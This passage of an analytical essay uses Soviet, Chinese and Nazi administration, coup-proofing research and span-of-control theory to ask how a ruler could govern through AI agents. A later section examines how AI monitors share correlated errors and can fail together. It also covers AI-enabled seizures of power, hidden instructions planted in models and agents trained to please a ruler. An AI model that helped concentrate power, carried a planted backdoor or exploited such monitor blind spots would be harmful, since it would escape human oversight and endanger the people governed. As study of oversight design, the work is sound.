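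One of the sixty points set up a kind of control loss that Williamson's model leaves out. The center would have two production plans, one that the country had to fulfil and a higher one that it expected to fulfil. Each locality had to treat the higher central plan as its own minimum and set a still higher plan for itself. If four successive levels did this and each raised the figure by 10 percent, a published target of 100 would reach the bottom as a requirement of 146.

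Later that year Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid growth in farming and industry that ended in famine. Hu Qiaomu said afterwards that the center had based its judgments on reports from many localities, and that errors at the top and at lower levels had reinforced each other. He was defending a leadership that had reason to spread the blame, but he also said that the local reports survive in the party's archive.

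According to Schoenhals, Mao's official biographers hold that three main channels of information guided him by the mid-1960s. Schoenhals examines the party's regular reports from lower levels, classified news bulletins written by journalists, and private contacts of which Mao was especially fond. Some of these sources bypassed the officials who ran the provinces.

The leaders had largely stopped believing the official reports, which were the channel designed to cover the whole country. Mao complained in 1957 that workers and peasants would chat with officials but not tell them what was really going on. In 1964 Liu Shaoqi warned officials that every level, from the province down to the village, would claim to know the true situation, but that only the village party branch did, and it would not tell them. "What you hear will be fabrications," he said. In 1967 a military commander in Qinghai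 province reported to Beijing that a group of protesters had rifles. Soldiers under his command killed 169 people while retaking a newspaper office from them, and investigators found no rifles.

Schoenhals notes that people had good reason to keep quiet, because the party had invited criticism in the 1950s and then condemned some of those who spoke frankly as "bourgeois rightists". Mao's power to punish therefore made his information worse. Sensors and AI agents could report on a harvest without fear of punishment, but they would still depend on officials for anything that only officials knew.

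### Deng's diagnosis

In 1980, four years after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping, by then the most influential leader in China, told a meeting of the party leadership that the party had put too much power into too few hands. "There is a limit to anyone's knowledge, experience and energy," he said (Deng 1980, *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*). By his account, most officials could decide nothing and spent their days writing reports, asking for instructions and passing documents around, while the few who could decide were "overburdened". He said leading bodies had taken on many matters that they could not handle and that factories and local communities could easily have settled.

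Deng had political reasons to say this. The meeting was to approve changes under which Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, gave up the post of premier, and a speech about people who held too many posts helped to justify that. But Deng gave up a post too, and he blamed the system more than Mao, saying that sound institutions could have restrained even him. His description of officials who referred everything upward also closely matches what Gregory found in Stalin's correspondence from a generation earlier.

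Stalin's and Mao's records show that a ruler cannot escape the attention bottleneck just by being powerful or feared, but two cases cannot prove that every ruler meets the same limit in the same place. Both men headed one-party states that tried to plan a whole economy, so far more decisions reached the top than in a government that leaves prices and production to markets. Both were also short of time and honest subordinates, so the cases cannot separate the effects of the two shortages. Any staff they added had careers, friends and fears of their own, so their records do not show what a staff without these would do.

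Deng thought officials escalated decisions partly because they had no power to make them and partly because nobody had written down what each post was responsible for. A ruler could give AI agents any amount of power to decide, but somebody would still have to write down what each agent was responsible for. Stalin and his lieutenants had avoided tying themselves to rules of that kind.

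## Commanding the coercive forces compared with governing

Holding power and governing make separate demands on a ruler's attention. A ruler keeps command of the armed forces and the police mostly by choosing their commanders, watching them, and giving orders in a crisis. Governing requires settling a steady flow of varied matters, such as taxes, food supplies, land disputes and broken bridges. Stalin complained that paperwork was piling up to his chest, but in a quarter of a century he never lost command of the army or the secret police.

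Suppose the army and police have 200 senior posts and each falls vacant every four years. The ruler then makes 50 appointments a year, which at two hours each take 100 hours, or ten working days of ten hours. If a million officials each refer one matter a year to the ruler, and each takes ten minutes, governing takes about 167,000 hours a year.

The real difference is probably smaller than these invented figures suggest. Gregory found that most of the Politburo's decisions in the 1930s concerned personnel. Stalin wanted reliable people in planning offices and ministries as well as in barracks, and a ruler who runs a whole economy has thousands of such posts to fill. An army also takes far more of a ruler's time once it is fighting, as Stalin's wartime office hours showed, so if coercion takes little of a ruler's attention, it does so mainly in peacetime.

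### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann made a similar distinction between two kinds of state power. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) defines despotic power as the range of actions that a state's leaders can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. He illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded if they are at hand. Leaders of modern democracies lack that power, but their states can tax people's income at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day. Mann distinguishes four types of state by whether they are high or low in each kind of power.

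| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, Assyria) | Authoritarian (roughly, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union) |

Command of the army and police gives a ruler despotic power, while governing depends on infrastructural power. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power to gain despotic power, because neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

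He also explained why an army is a poor tool for governing. Soldiers can control everyday behavior only where they are close by and well supplied, so their control is limited to pockets of territory and the roads between them, and it works badly on peasant farming. The threat of a punitive expedition reaches much further, but it secures only outward compliance, such as tribute and the absence of revolt, and is not enough to get work like drain repair done. A ruler can get outward compliance from a large territory with little attention, because most people comply without anyone sending troops.

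AI-run police might remove part of Mann's limit, since drones and cameras could put the ruler's force close to everyone. It would still be hard to use that force to run a farm or a town well, for reasons the political scientist James C. Scott gave in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argued that officials make society "legible", meaning easy to read from the center, with tools such as land registers, fixed surnames and standard measures. These help officials tax and conscript people but leave out most of what local people know. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce of the same age, which were easy to count. The first generation grew well, but later ones did worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy.

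Scott's account of Soviet collective farms shows that a state can control people while managing their work badly. The farms produced food inefficiently, but they let officials dictate what peasants grew, take a large share of the grain and break rural resistance. AI agents could record far more about a field than a land register does, which weakens Scott's point that states rely on simplified records. They would have more trouble with another problem he describes, that people hide things from officials who might tax or punish them.

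### A purge that local officials kept going

In 1929 Stalin began a campaign against managers and engineers whom he accused of "wrecking", or deliberate sabotage. He left most of the work to local party committees, the ordinary police and the local secret police. Managers in the Donbass region reported that more than half of their specialists were in prison. When output suffered, the Politburo reversed course and on 20 January 1931 told local party bodies not to remove the directors of major works without Moscow's approval.

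In Gregory's account of what followed, a factory director reported in February that the party organization in Rostov had installed its own managers and handed the old ones to the secret police and the courts. Moscow censured the organization in March. In May and June the Politburo had to promise one accused plant director normal working conditions. In late June the Central Committee held a special meeting on the harassment of managers, and the government then made it illegal to arrest a director without his ministry's agreement. In August the Central Committee dismissed a local party leader for putting party men in managers' jobs. In April 1933, 27 months after the original instruction, it was still rebuking local bodies for interference, although by then "interference" may have meant something milder than arrest.

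Stalin started the campaign with little attention, but the leadership had to spend much more to stop it, even taking up the case of a single plant director. A ruler has an interest in blaming subordinates for his own excesses, so some of the rebukes may have been for show. But many of them were internal, and Gregory takes them as evidence that the center really could not control its local officials. The Politburo responded by concentrating the power to punish in the interior ministry and the procurator's office, which later carried out the Great Terror of 1937–38.

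### Quotas for executions

On 30 July 1937 Ezhov, the head of the secret police, signed Order 00447 against "former kulaks, criminals, and other anti-Soviet elements". Kulak was the Soviet term for a more prosperous peasant. According to Gregory's *The Great Terror*, the order gave each of 64 regions one quota for executions and another for terms of eight to ten years in the camps. The labor camps, counted as a 65th region, had a quota for executions only. The 129 quotas totaled 75,950 executions and 193,000 camp terms, so each quota from Moscow covered about 2,000 people on average.

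Tribunals of three officials, called troikas, confirmed the sentences without seeing the accused. On 9 October 1937 the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death. If it sat for ten hours, it spent an average of 55 seconds on each case. With quotas, the center did not have to examine cases, and nobody below it had time to.

Ezhov forbade the regions to exceed their quotas without permission but invited them to ask for more. According to NeMoskva (2025), the head of the Omsk troika asked for a higher quota on 1 August, four days before the operation was due to start, when he had already arrested more than 3,000 people. A Politburo resolution of 31 January 1938, in the Bukovsky Archive (2017), an online collection of Soviet documents, told most regions to finish by 15 February. The Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016) records that on 4 February the region's leaders telegraphed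 Stalin that they had sentenced the 9,600 people in their quota and wanted 3,000 more executions and 2,000 more camp terms. Two weeks later the Politburo raised Ukraine's quota by 30,000, according to the archive's *Great Terror in Ukraine* (2016).

Soviet factory managers rarely asked for higher targets, but regional leaders did ask for higher quotas of victims. Gregory attributes the difference to what each group feared. The regional leaders believed that if they did not ask for more victims, Moscow would think them sluggish or even treat them as enemies. Subordinates given a quota can therefore go well past the ruler's first figure as easily as they can fall short of it.

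The operation was supposed to last four months but lasted sixteen. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, which draws on the historian Nicolas Werth, counts 767,000 people sentenced in total. The police shot 387,000 of them, five times the original quota for executions. Gregory's figure of 681,000 shot under the order probably includes the terror's other operations.

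Moscow did not lose control of the numbers, however. Graziosi (2008), in *Nicolas Werth, L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs*, a review of Werth's book on the terror, reports that the Politburo approved 184,750 additional victims and Ezhov approved about 300,000. With the original quotas, the total is about 754,000, which is within 2 percent of the number sentenced, and the gap means little because one of these figures is rounded. Somebody in Moscow evidently authorized nearly all the sentences, although historians do not know how much freedom Stalin gave Ezhov.

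Moscow did not control who the victims were. Once the police had worked through their card files of suspects, they invented conspiracies to meet their quotas. In Sverdlovsk, one group of officers wrote confessions and another forced prisoners to sign them. Police also falsified victims' social origins so that their statistics showed the groups Moscow had named. Even if Stalin had studied the reports closely, he could not have learned from them whether the police had punished the people he had in mind.

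The quotas still restrained the police to some extent. Parallel operations against national minorities had no quotas, and the police shot about 80 percent of the roughly 120,000 people of Polish descent they arrested, compared with about half of those sentenced under Order 00447. Some of this difference reflects Stalin's own wishes, because he urged Ezhov in writing to wipe out the supposed Polish spies.

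The quotas saved Stalin time per victim, but the terror as a whole took a great deal of his attention. Ezhov met him fifteen times in the four weeks before the order, sometimes for more than three hours. When the state prosecutor wanted to try several managers for "sabotaging" Leningrad's trolleybuses, Stalin replied in detail and chose which article of the criminal code to apply.

He also dealt with the Soviet elite by name. The police sent him lists of people to be tried by a military court, most of whom faced execution. *Stalin's execution lists*, on Bessmertny Barak, a website that commemorates victims of Soviet repression, counts 46,255 names on the 390 surviving lists and finds Stalin's signature on 357 of them. Twenty-two lists are dated 3 January 1938. If they were of average length, they held about 2,600 names, and spending a minute on each would have taken him 43 hours. Stalin can't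 have considered most of these people individually, but he had at least seen a list of them. For ordinary victims, who made up more than 90 percent of the total, he had only numbers. Dividing his attention this way makes sense for a ruler who wants to keep power, because officials and officers could threaten him in ways that peasants could not.

*Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447 (2010)* concludes that the regions played a "significant, but subordinate" part. Graziosi likewise accepts Werth's view that the operations slipped partly out of control in late 1937, although Stalin could have stopped them at any time. He ended them in November 1938, far more easily than the Politburo had ended the purge of managers. One likely reason is that the troikas got their powers directly from Moscow, whereas in 1931 many local bodies had their own means of harassing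 a factory.

### Working towards the Führer

Adolf Hitler gave his subordinates much less direction than Stalin gave his. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, says he usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading files and thought that many problems would sort themselves out if left alone. His ministers had stopped meeting as a cabinet by early 1938. That October Hans Lammers, the only link between Hitler and the ministries, begged for an audience because urgent matters had been building up for nearly seven weeks.

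Kershaw took his title from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the food ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything he intended, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". Those who did so could expect Hitler to make their work legal afterwards. Hitler supplied a broad aim, rival subordinates proposed ways to pursue it, and he rarely stopped the most radical proposals. Ambitious subordinates therefore had a reason to go further than their rivals.

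In May 1942 Arthur Greiser, who governed a part of Poland that Germany had annexed, proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and that Hitler should decide. Greiser answered that he saw no need to ask Hitler again, because Hitler had told him to use his own judgement about the Jews. Greiser treated permission on one matter as permission on another, and he decided himself whether to consult Hitler.

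Hitler authorized the murder of mentally ill and disabled people in a few lines on his private notepaper, and by mid-1941 his subordinates had killed more than 70,000. This is the strongest evidence that coercion can require very little of a ruler's attention.

It is harder to say how much control Hitler lost. On his central aims, conquest and the persecution of the Jews, subordinates who guessed his wishes gave him what he wanted without detailed orders. But he had announced those aims for years, and they could not have worked out from his speeches how to divide scarce steel among factories. Kershaw describes a growing tangle of overlapping agencies that could not make coherent policy. A ruler may benefit from rivalry among his security services, but rivalry among agencies makes it hard for an administration to pursue one plan.

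In a note, Kershaw qualifies his picture of a distant Hitler. Hitler intervened in civilian matters more than historians once thought, though usually after a favorite had told him one side of the story. From the middle of the war he held daily military conferences and interfered in detail, often with disastrous results.

AI agents that infer what their ruler wants would do what Willikens asked of officials. The agents might have no careers to advance, which would remove one pressure towards extremes, but training that rewarded them for pleasing the ruler could bring it back. They would also have to choose, as Greiser did, when to ask the ruler. A ruler could insist that no AI agent use lethal force without an explicit order, but would then have to consider every such order.

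### Whether bad government endangers the ruler

If AI systems loyal to one person replaced soldiers and police, which Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes as possible, the ruler would have fewer commanders to choose and watch. Software might also be better than Soviet officials were at keeping to a limit or stopping when ordered. Choosing whom to use force against would still take the ruler's attention, unless he let the machines choose by filling quotas or guessing his wishes. Such a ruler might hold power with little effort and still govern badly.

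Mann gives a reason to think that a ruler who governs badly would eventually lose power. He agreed with the sociologist Talcott Parsons that force alone soon "deflates" as a basis for order. Soldiers can change sides. In Petrograd in early 1917, bread shortages brought crowds into the streets, troops ordered to fire on the crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Forces also need food, fuel and weapons, which a badly run economy may fail to supply. Kershaw thinks that the disorder of Hitler's regime made its end certain, but his argument depends on a war that Hitler chose and lost to a stronger coalition.

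Some rulers, however, have stayed in power through famines. Millions died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and in the Chinese famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Yet Stalin ruled for another twenty years and the Soviet system outlived him, while Mao ruled until his death. Both regimes took grain from the countryside to feed the cities and the army, and the hungry peasants were scattered and poorly placed to organize. Hitler's domestic opponents also failed to bring him down, and Kershaw notes that the officers who tried to kill him in 1944 knew they had little popular support.

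AI-run forces would further improve the ruler's chances of survival. Drones have no hungry relatives, so a bread shortage could not turn them against the ruler as one helped to turn the Petrograd garrison. But drones need electricity, chips and spare parts, so the power stations and factories that supply them have to keep working. The ruler could neglect schools, courts and farms for a long time, but would have to make sure this part of the economy was well run, or trust AI agents to run it.

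Foreign rivals would be harder to neglect. Mann observed that states rarely keep the techniques of power to themselves. Writing helped the early Mesopotamian states to rule, but simpler scripts later strengthened traders and small, loosely organized peoples who competed with the empires. Other states would probably acquire AI-run forces too, and a better-governed state could build more of them. A ruler who governs badly is therefore more likely to be brought down by defeat abroad than by a revolt at home, though that could take decades. A ruler who faced no serious rival might govern badly for as long as he lived.

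## Rival agencies as a check on subordinates

A ruler who commands an army and a secret police cannot personally watch the people who run them. Many autocrats have therefore given several agencies the same task, such as by keeping a presidential guard alongside the regular army or having two or three intelligence services monitor the same ministries. Each agency has a reason to report the failures and plots of the others to the ruler, and none has enough men or information to act alone. The ruler must pay for the duplicate agencies.

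### How much a second inspector adds

The political scientist Martin Landau defended this kind of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers make reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares, and he thought that overlapping offices could do the same for a government. If each monitor independently misses 10 percent of failures, two together miss 1 percent and three miss 0.1 percent.

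Monitors can also miss something for a reason they share, such as a forged report that all of them trust. Suppose each monitor misses a share *q* of failures, and a fraction *c* of those misses comes from a cause that affects every monitor at once. Then *n* monitors together miss

$$M = cq + (1-cq)\left(\frac{q-cq}{1-cq}\right)^n$$

With *q* at 10 percent, this gives the following.

| Misses with a shared cause (*c*) | 1 monitor | 2 monitors | 3 monitors | 10 monitors |
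|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| One in ten | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If even one miss in ten has a shared cause, three monitors together miss about eleven times as much as three independent ones would, and adding seven more barely helps.

Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. A monitor who wrongly suspects 1 percent of a million loyal officials flags 10,000 people. Three independent monitors flag about 29,700 in total, and at six minutes a case the ruler would need 297 ten-hour days to review them. Requiring every agency's consent before anyone can act causes a similar problem. If each of three agencies independently blocks 5 percent of legitimate orders, about 14 percent of those orders fail.

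Landau's arithmetic assumes that monitors don't respond to one another. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) uses a game-theoretic model in which a political superior chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies choose their own policies and effort. Duplication can help a superior whose aims the agencies don't share. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the superior's aims, because each agency may then leave the work to the others, and several can achieve less than one.

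A simpler example than Ting's shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an inspector gains 1 whenever a failure comes to light, whoever finds it, and loses *ke*²/2 by working hard enough to catch it with probability *e*. Working alone, he chooses *e* = 1/*k*, or 90 percent if *k* is 1.11. With a second inspector, his effort matters only when the other misses the failure, so each chooses *e* = 1/(1 + *k*), or 47 percent. Two inspectors together catch 72 percent of failures and three catch 74 percent, both less than the 90 percent that one catches alone.

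The ruler can get the inspectors working hard again by rewarding each one for the offences he finds himself. Two inspectors would then catch 99 percent of offences together, but both would gain from inventing offences, as Soviet police did when they had quotas to meet.

### Rival forces and coups

Political scientists call the creation of armed rivals to the regular army counterbalancing. It is one form of coup-proofing, their term for measures against military takeovers. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) compares Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. All three governments had built parallel armed forces and several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and had their own channels to the leadership. Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases show how rulers counterbalance but provide little evidence that it kept them in power.

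Using data on many countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies, De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that counterbalancing with rival forces made coup attempts less likely to succeed. It worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. A rival force can therefore protect the ruler even if it learns nothing about the plot beforehand.

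Counterbalancing can also provoke the coups it is meant to prevent. An earlier conference paper by De Bruin found that it often did, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) traces this to resentment within the regular army. The extra attempts could cancel out the lower chance that each one succeeds. If a country would otherwise have one coup attempt in ten years with an even chance of success, halving the chance of success while doubling the number of attempts leaves the expected number of successful coups unchanged. Soldiers who resist a coup can also turn it into a civil war.

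Rulers who expect a coup are the most likely to create rival forces, so some of the attempts that follow would have happened anyway. That makes it hard to measure how many coups counterbalancing provokes, and researchers disagree about the overall effect. The Peace Research Institute Oslo published a review of De Bruin's book by a researcher whose own work had left them "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Powell concluded in a doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing does prevent coups. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since coup-proofing can include measures besides rival forces, such as generous pay for officers.

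Powell also found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when a high risk of a coup coincided with heavy coup-proofing of their forces. Sheena Greitens offers an explanation in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), a study mainly of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. A dictator who most fears a coup splits up the security services and staffs them from a narrow, trusted group. This protects him from his officers, but the services compete, keep information from each other and know little about the wider population. The dictator is therefore less informed about the population, and the services use more violence against it. In Taiwan, she argues, state violence declined after the government brought its competing services under tighter central control in the 1950s.

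Creating a rival force is also dangerous, because the army may anticipate it and retaliate. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage it despite this risk, starting from the view in existing research that timing is essential.

### Soviet inspectors

Stalin's regime applied the same method to the whole administration. Gregory describes how party offices, state bodies, military inspectors and the secret police all checked whether officials carried out orders from the center. The main inspectorate failed to enforce the leadership's policies during the famine of 1932–33, and in 1934 the party replaced it with two bodies. According to Rees, the Commission of Soviet Control reported to the government and the Commission of Party Control to the Politburo.

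Belova's *Economic Crime and Punishment* uses the party commission's secret files to study its work in the 1930s. The commission's staff could interrogate officials up to the rank of minister, including secret police officials. Its representatives in the provinces did not answer to provincial party leaders, which helped because local officials protected one another. A local party boss's record suffered when factories in his area missed their targets, so he had a reason to cover for their managers, and anyone who made trouble for the group lost his post. A ruler could not treat the party committee, the prosecutor and the court as three independent monitors, because they often shared a reason to stay silent.

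Belova's examples suggest that this was common. The prosecutor responsible for the railways at Poltava had investigated 53 thefts and taken six to court. In the Kuibyshev region the commission dismissed 70 of 120 judges. In Bukhara files had disappeared from both the party committee and the prosecutor's office.

An honest manager could not avoid breaking the rules. If his allotted materials failed to arrive, he had to send unofficial agents to find more, hide their pay in his budget, and sell goods outside the plan to cover the cost. Belova counts more than five violations before the manager has gained anything for himself. An inspection would therefore find offences by loyal and disloyal managers alike. If 95 percent of loyal managers and all disloyal ones had broken some rule, finding a violation would raise the odds of disloyalty by only about 5 percent. The inspectors had to decide which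 offences mattered, which gave them real authority over the managers. Their case files never cited the paragraph of the legal code that someone had broken.

Inspection also depended on the rank of the official being inspected. Gregory reports that outside supervision of the transport ministry, which had irritated the previous minister, virtually stopped when Kaganovich took over in February 1935. Stalin had made Kaganovich the first head of the party's control commission a year earlier.

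Ministers fought constantly to limit the inspectors' influence, and Rees adds that the inspectors often pushed policy towards extremes. Inspectors could be severe because they were responsible for finding offences and not for output, whereas ministers had to keep factories running.

### Disputes that come back to the ruler

Rivalry can save a ruler attention, because a dispute shows him where to look. Stalin valued Voznesensky's open objections for this reason. He said he paid attention to disagreements and why they arose, and complained that his other lieutenants settled theirs among themselves before coming to him: "They vote and then they hide." Lieutenants who expected their rivals to use any quarrel against them had good reason to appear united, so Stalin learned less from their rivalry than the number of rivals would suggest.

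When rivals did not agree in private, they appealed to Stalin. Kaganovich recalled that he and the minister of heavy industry took their complaints about investment to Stalin, although Molotov wanted the complaints to go to the government he headed. Stalin complained that the Politburo was turning from a directing body into a "court of appeals", and in 1931 he objected that the minister of heavy industry was using it to reopen decisions it had already made. These appeals added to the petitions that already burdened the Politburo.

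Some disputes threatened the regime itself. Rees reports that in 1931 Stalin worried that quarrels among Molotov, the head of the planning commission and the minister of heavy industry could split the ruling group, and he counted on Kaganovich to restrain the minister. Stalin had enough rivals to play off against each other, but he worked to keep them together.

Splitting up organizations to control them added to the work of coordinating them. Rees counts one industrial ministry in 1932 and twenty-two by 1941, an increase that partly reflected an attempt to make them easier to direct. Twenty-two ministries form 231 pairs that might quarrel over materials. He describes an enormous strain on the central bodies that had to coordinate them.

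Even well-behaved rivals would create a lot of work for the ruler. Suppose three agencies independently judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases each day, and each is right 90 percent of the time. They would disagree on about 270 cases, which would take the ruler thirteen and a half hours to settle at three minutes each. If he lets the majority decide, he spends no time on them and about 28 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, but two agencies acting together can overrule the third without his knowledge.

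### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

AI monitors would not seek promotion or lose interest because another monitor was also working, so a ruler could avoid some of the problems Ting describes. Several AI systems could check every case, and a program could compare their answers. This would help only to the extent that the systems made different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Pairs from the same company agreed two to seven percentage points more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different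 companies. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked an answer correct if it would have made the same mistake.

The rate at which pairs of models agree does not measure how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same questions to 67 models from 21 makers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen's estimate from the correlations between pairs was 2.1 percent. The whole panel was also wrong on 7.9 percent of programming tasks and 12.7 percent of graduate science questions that required written answers. Voting among the models cannot produce a right answer to any of these questions. The study is a preprint by one author at a company, and the mathematics result depends on few problems, some of which may have faulty answer keys.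 But such errors would have to be common to explain all three figures.

Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more reliable than they are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models. The best model answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the worst 57.7 percent. On questions requiring a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The wrong answers often still sounded responsive, and only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. A ruler who read several such answers would need to know some law to tell which, if any, was right.

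People make shared mistakes too. In a well-known experiment from the 1980s, which *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written separately by different people can fail together. The correlation seems to be much stronger among language models, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from three makers on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

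$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of such models would be worth more than 1.3. Three people at 0.2 are worth 2.1, and a large group approaches five. The three models were old ones by late 2026, but Kim and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect that better models make more independent mistakes.

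### Copies of one model and models from different makers

Running one model several times can catch slips that vary from run to run, but not the blind spots its copies share. Using different models helps, though less than their number suggests. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models interpret fifteen invented psychotherapy cases. By a standard measure of variety, the sixteen produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct interpretations, compared with 1.43 for one model asked repeatedly. The cases have no single correct answer, so the study measures variety of opinion, not shared error. All the models also followed the same detailed template, which probably made their answers more alike.

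*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) gives a clearer measure of how much the choice of models matters. It compares 38 models in pairs by how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten the other's, after allowing for which characters each model used most. On ten other tests, the pairs that differed most by this measure shared about half as much error beyond chance as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 1 is the maximum), but they still failed together more often than chance predicts. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared failure in the same way, so a ruler could not pick independent monitors by noticing that they express different views.

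Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two AI systems are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that AI companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test against the same problems. It cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131, a useful gain. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as independence would predict.

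Giving monitors separate sources of evidence may matter more than using different models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approved an action if two of them agreed. When all three read the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3 percent of the time. Using different models lowered this only to 96.8 percent, while giving the reviewers separate routes to the evidence lowered it to 6.7 percent. The simulation's programmers decided how reviewers would respond to bad evidence, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure real systems. The result fits the logic of Quinlivan's security agencies, which had their own lines to the leadership. A ruler who wanted to know whether a harvest had failed would learn more from one AI system reading satellite images and another reading market prices than from three systems reading the same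 governor's report.

Separate evidence would also produce more disagreement, which rose from 26 to 91 percent in the simulation. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it means more cases for someone to resolve. A panel whose members always fail together sends the ruler no disputes and passes every shared mistake.

All these measurements concern mistakes, whereas counterbalancing is mainly a defense against betrayal. Models from different makers may protect better against betrayal than against error. An engineer who hides an instruction in one company's model has not changed its competitor's, and a ruler could require both models to approve an order to use force. Someone who planted misleading text on the public internet might still influence both, because both train on it. Monitors also judge each action against the order given, so if the order is wrong, they will all approve the wrong action,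 however many there are.

De Bruin found that rival forces protect rulers because some soldiers resist. Similarly, a second AI system protects the ruler only if it can stop the first, which requires control of something the first needs, such as fuel, ammunition or communications. The ruler would also have to keep each system's engineers away from the other system, since an engineer who can change both can turn them to the same purpose.

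## Studies of executives' and heads of government's time and spans

Every rival agency a ruler sets up adds another head who reports to him. Writers on organization long advised superiors to keep the number of direct reports small, and armies had done so for centuries before anyone tried to prove the advice right. Later researchers counted executives' direct reports and recorded how the executives spent their days.

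### The rule of few subordinates

Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921) that the average human brain could handle between three and six others. He thought that two experienced heads of branches would leave a man without enough to do, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. He recommended a number nearer three at the top of an organization and nearer six at the bottom, where each subordinate has less responsibility. He described a politician who, while temporarily in charge of munitions, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself, held up everyone else's work, and nearly died of overwork.

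Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, an article that first appeared in 1933, quoted Hamilton and tried to prove him right by arithmetic. Supervisors, he argued, measure their load by the number of people under them and overlook the relationships among those people. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone and also with each in the presence of the other, because people behave differently in company. He must also keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. Two subordinates therefore make six relationships, and *n* subordinates make

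$$R = n\left(\frac{2^n}{2} + n - 1\right)$$

A more sparing count, which includes each pair and each group only once, gives 2ⁿ + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 − 1.

| Subordinates | Relationships, fullest count | Relationships, sparing count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 222 | 78 |
| 10 | 5,210 | 1,068 |

Adding a fifth subordinate roughly doubles the number of relationships by either count, and adding a sixth roughly doubles it again. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

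Graicunas's arithmetic is right, but his limit on the number of subordinates does not follow from it. He assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce. His other evidence was that most people can repeat back no more than six digits after hearing them once. He also counted every possible relationship, whether or not it ever needs the supervisor's attention. By his formula, a head of government with twenty ministers has more than 10 million relationships to watch. Cabinets of about that size are common, so nearly all of those relationships must either need no supervision or not get it.

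Graicunas made an exception for routine work and for subordinates whose work does not affect their colleagues' work. Six people reported to the general of a British infantry division in the First World War, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. The exception is more useful than the rule for thinking about AI agents. A thousand agents that each handle one district's pension claims add only a thousand relationships. They would add many more if they competed for the same trucks or budget.

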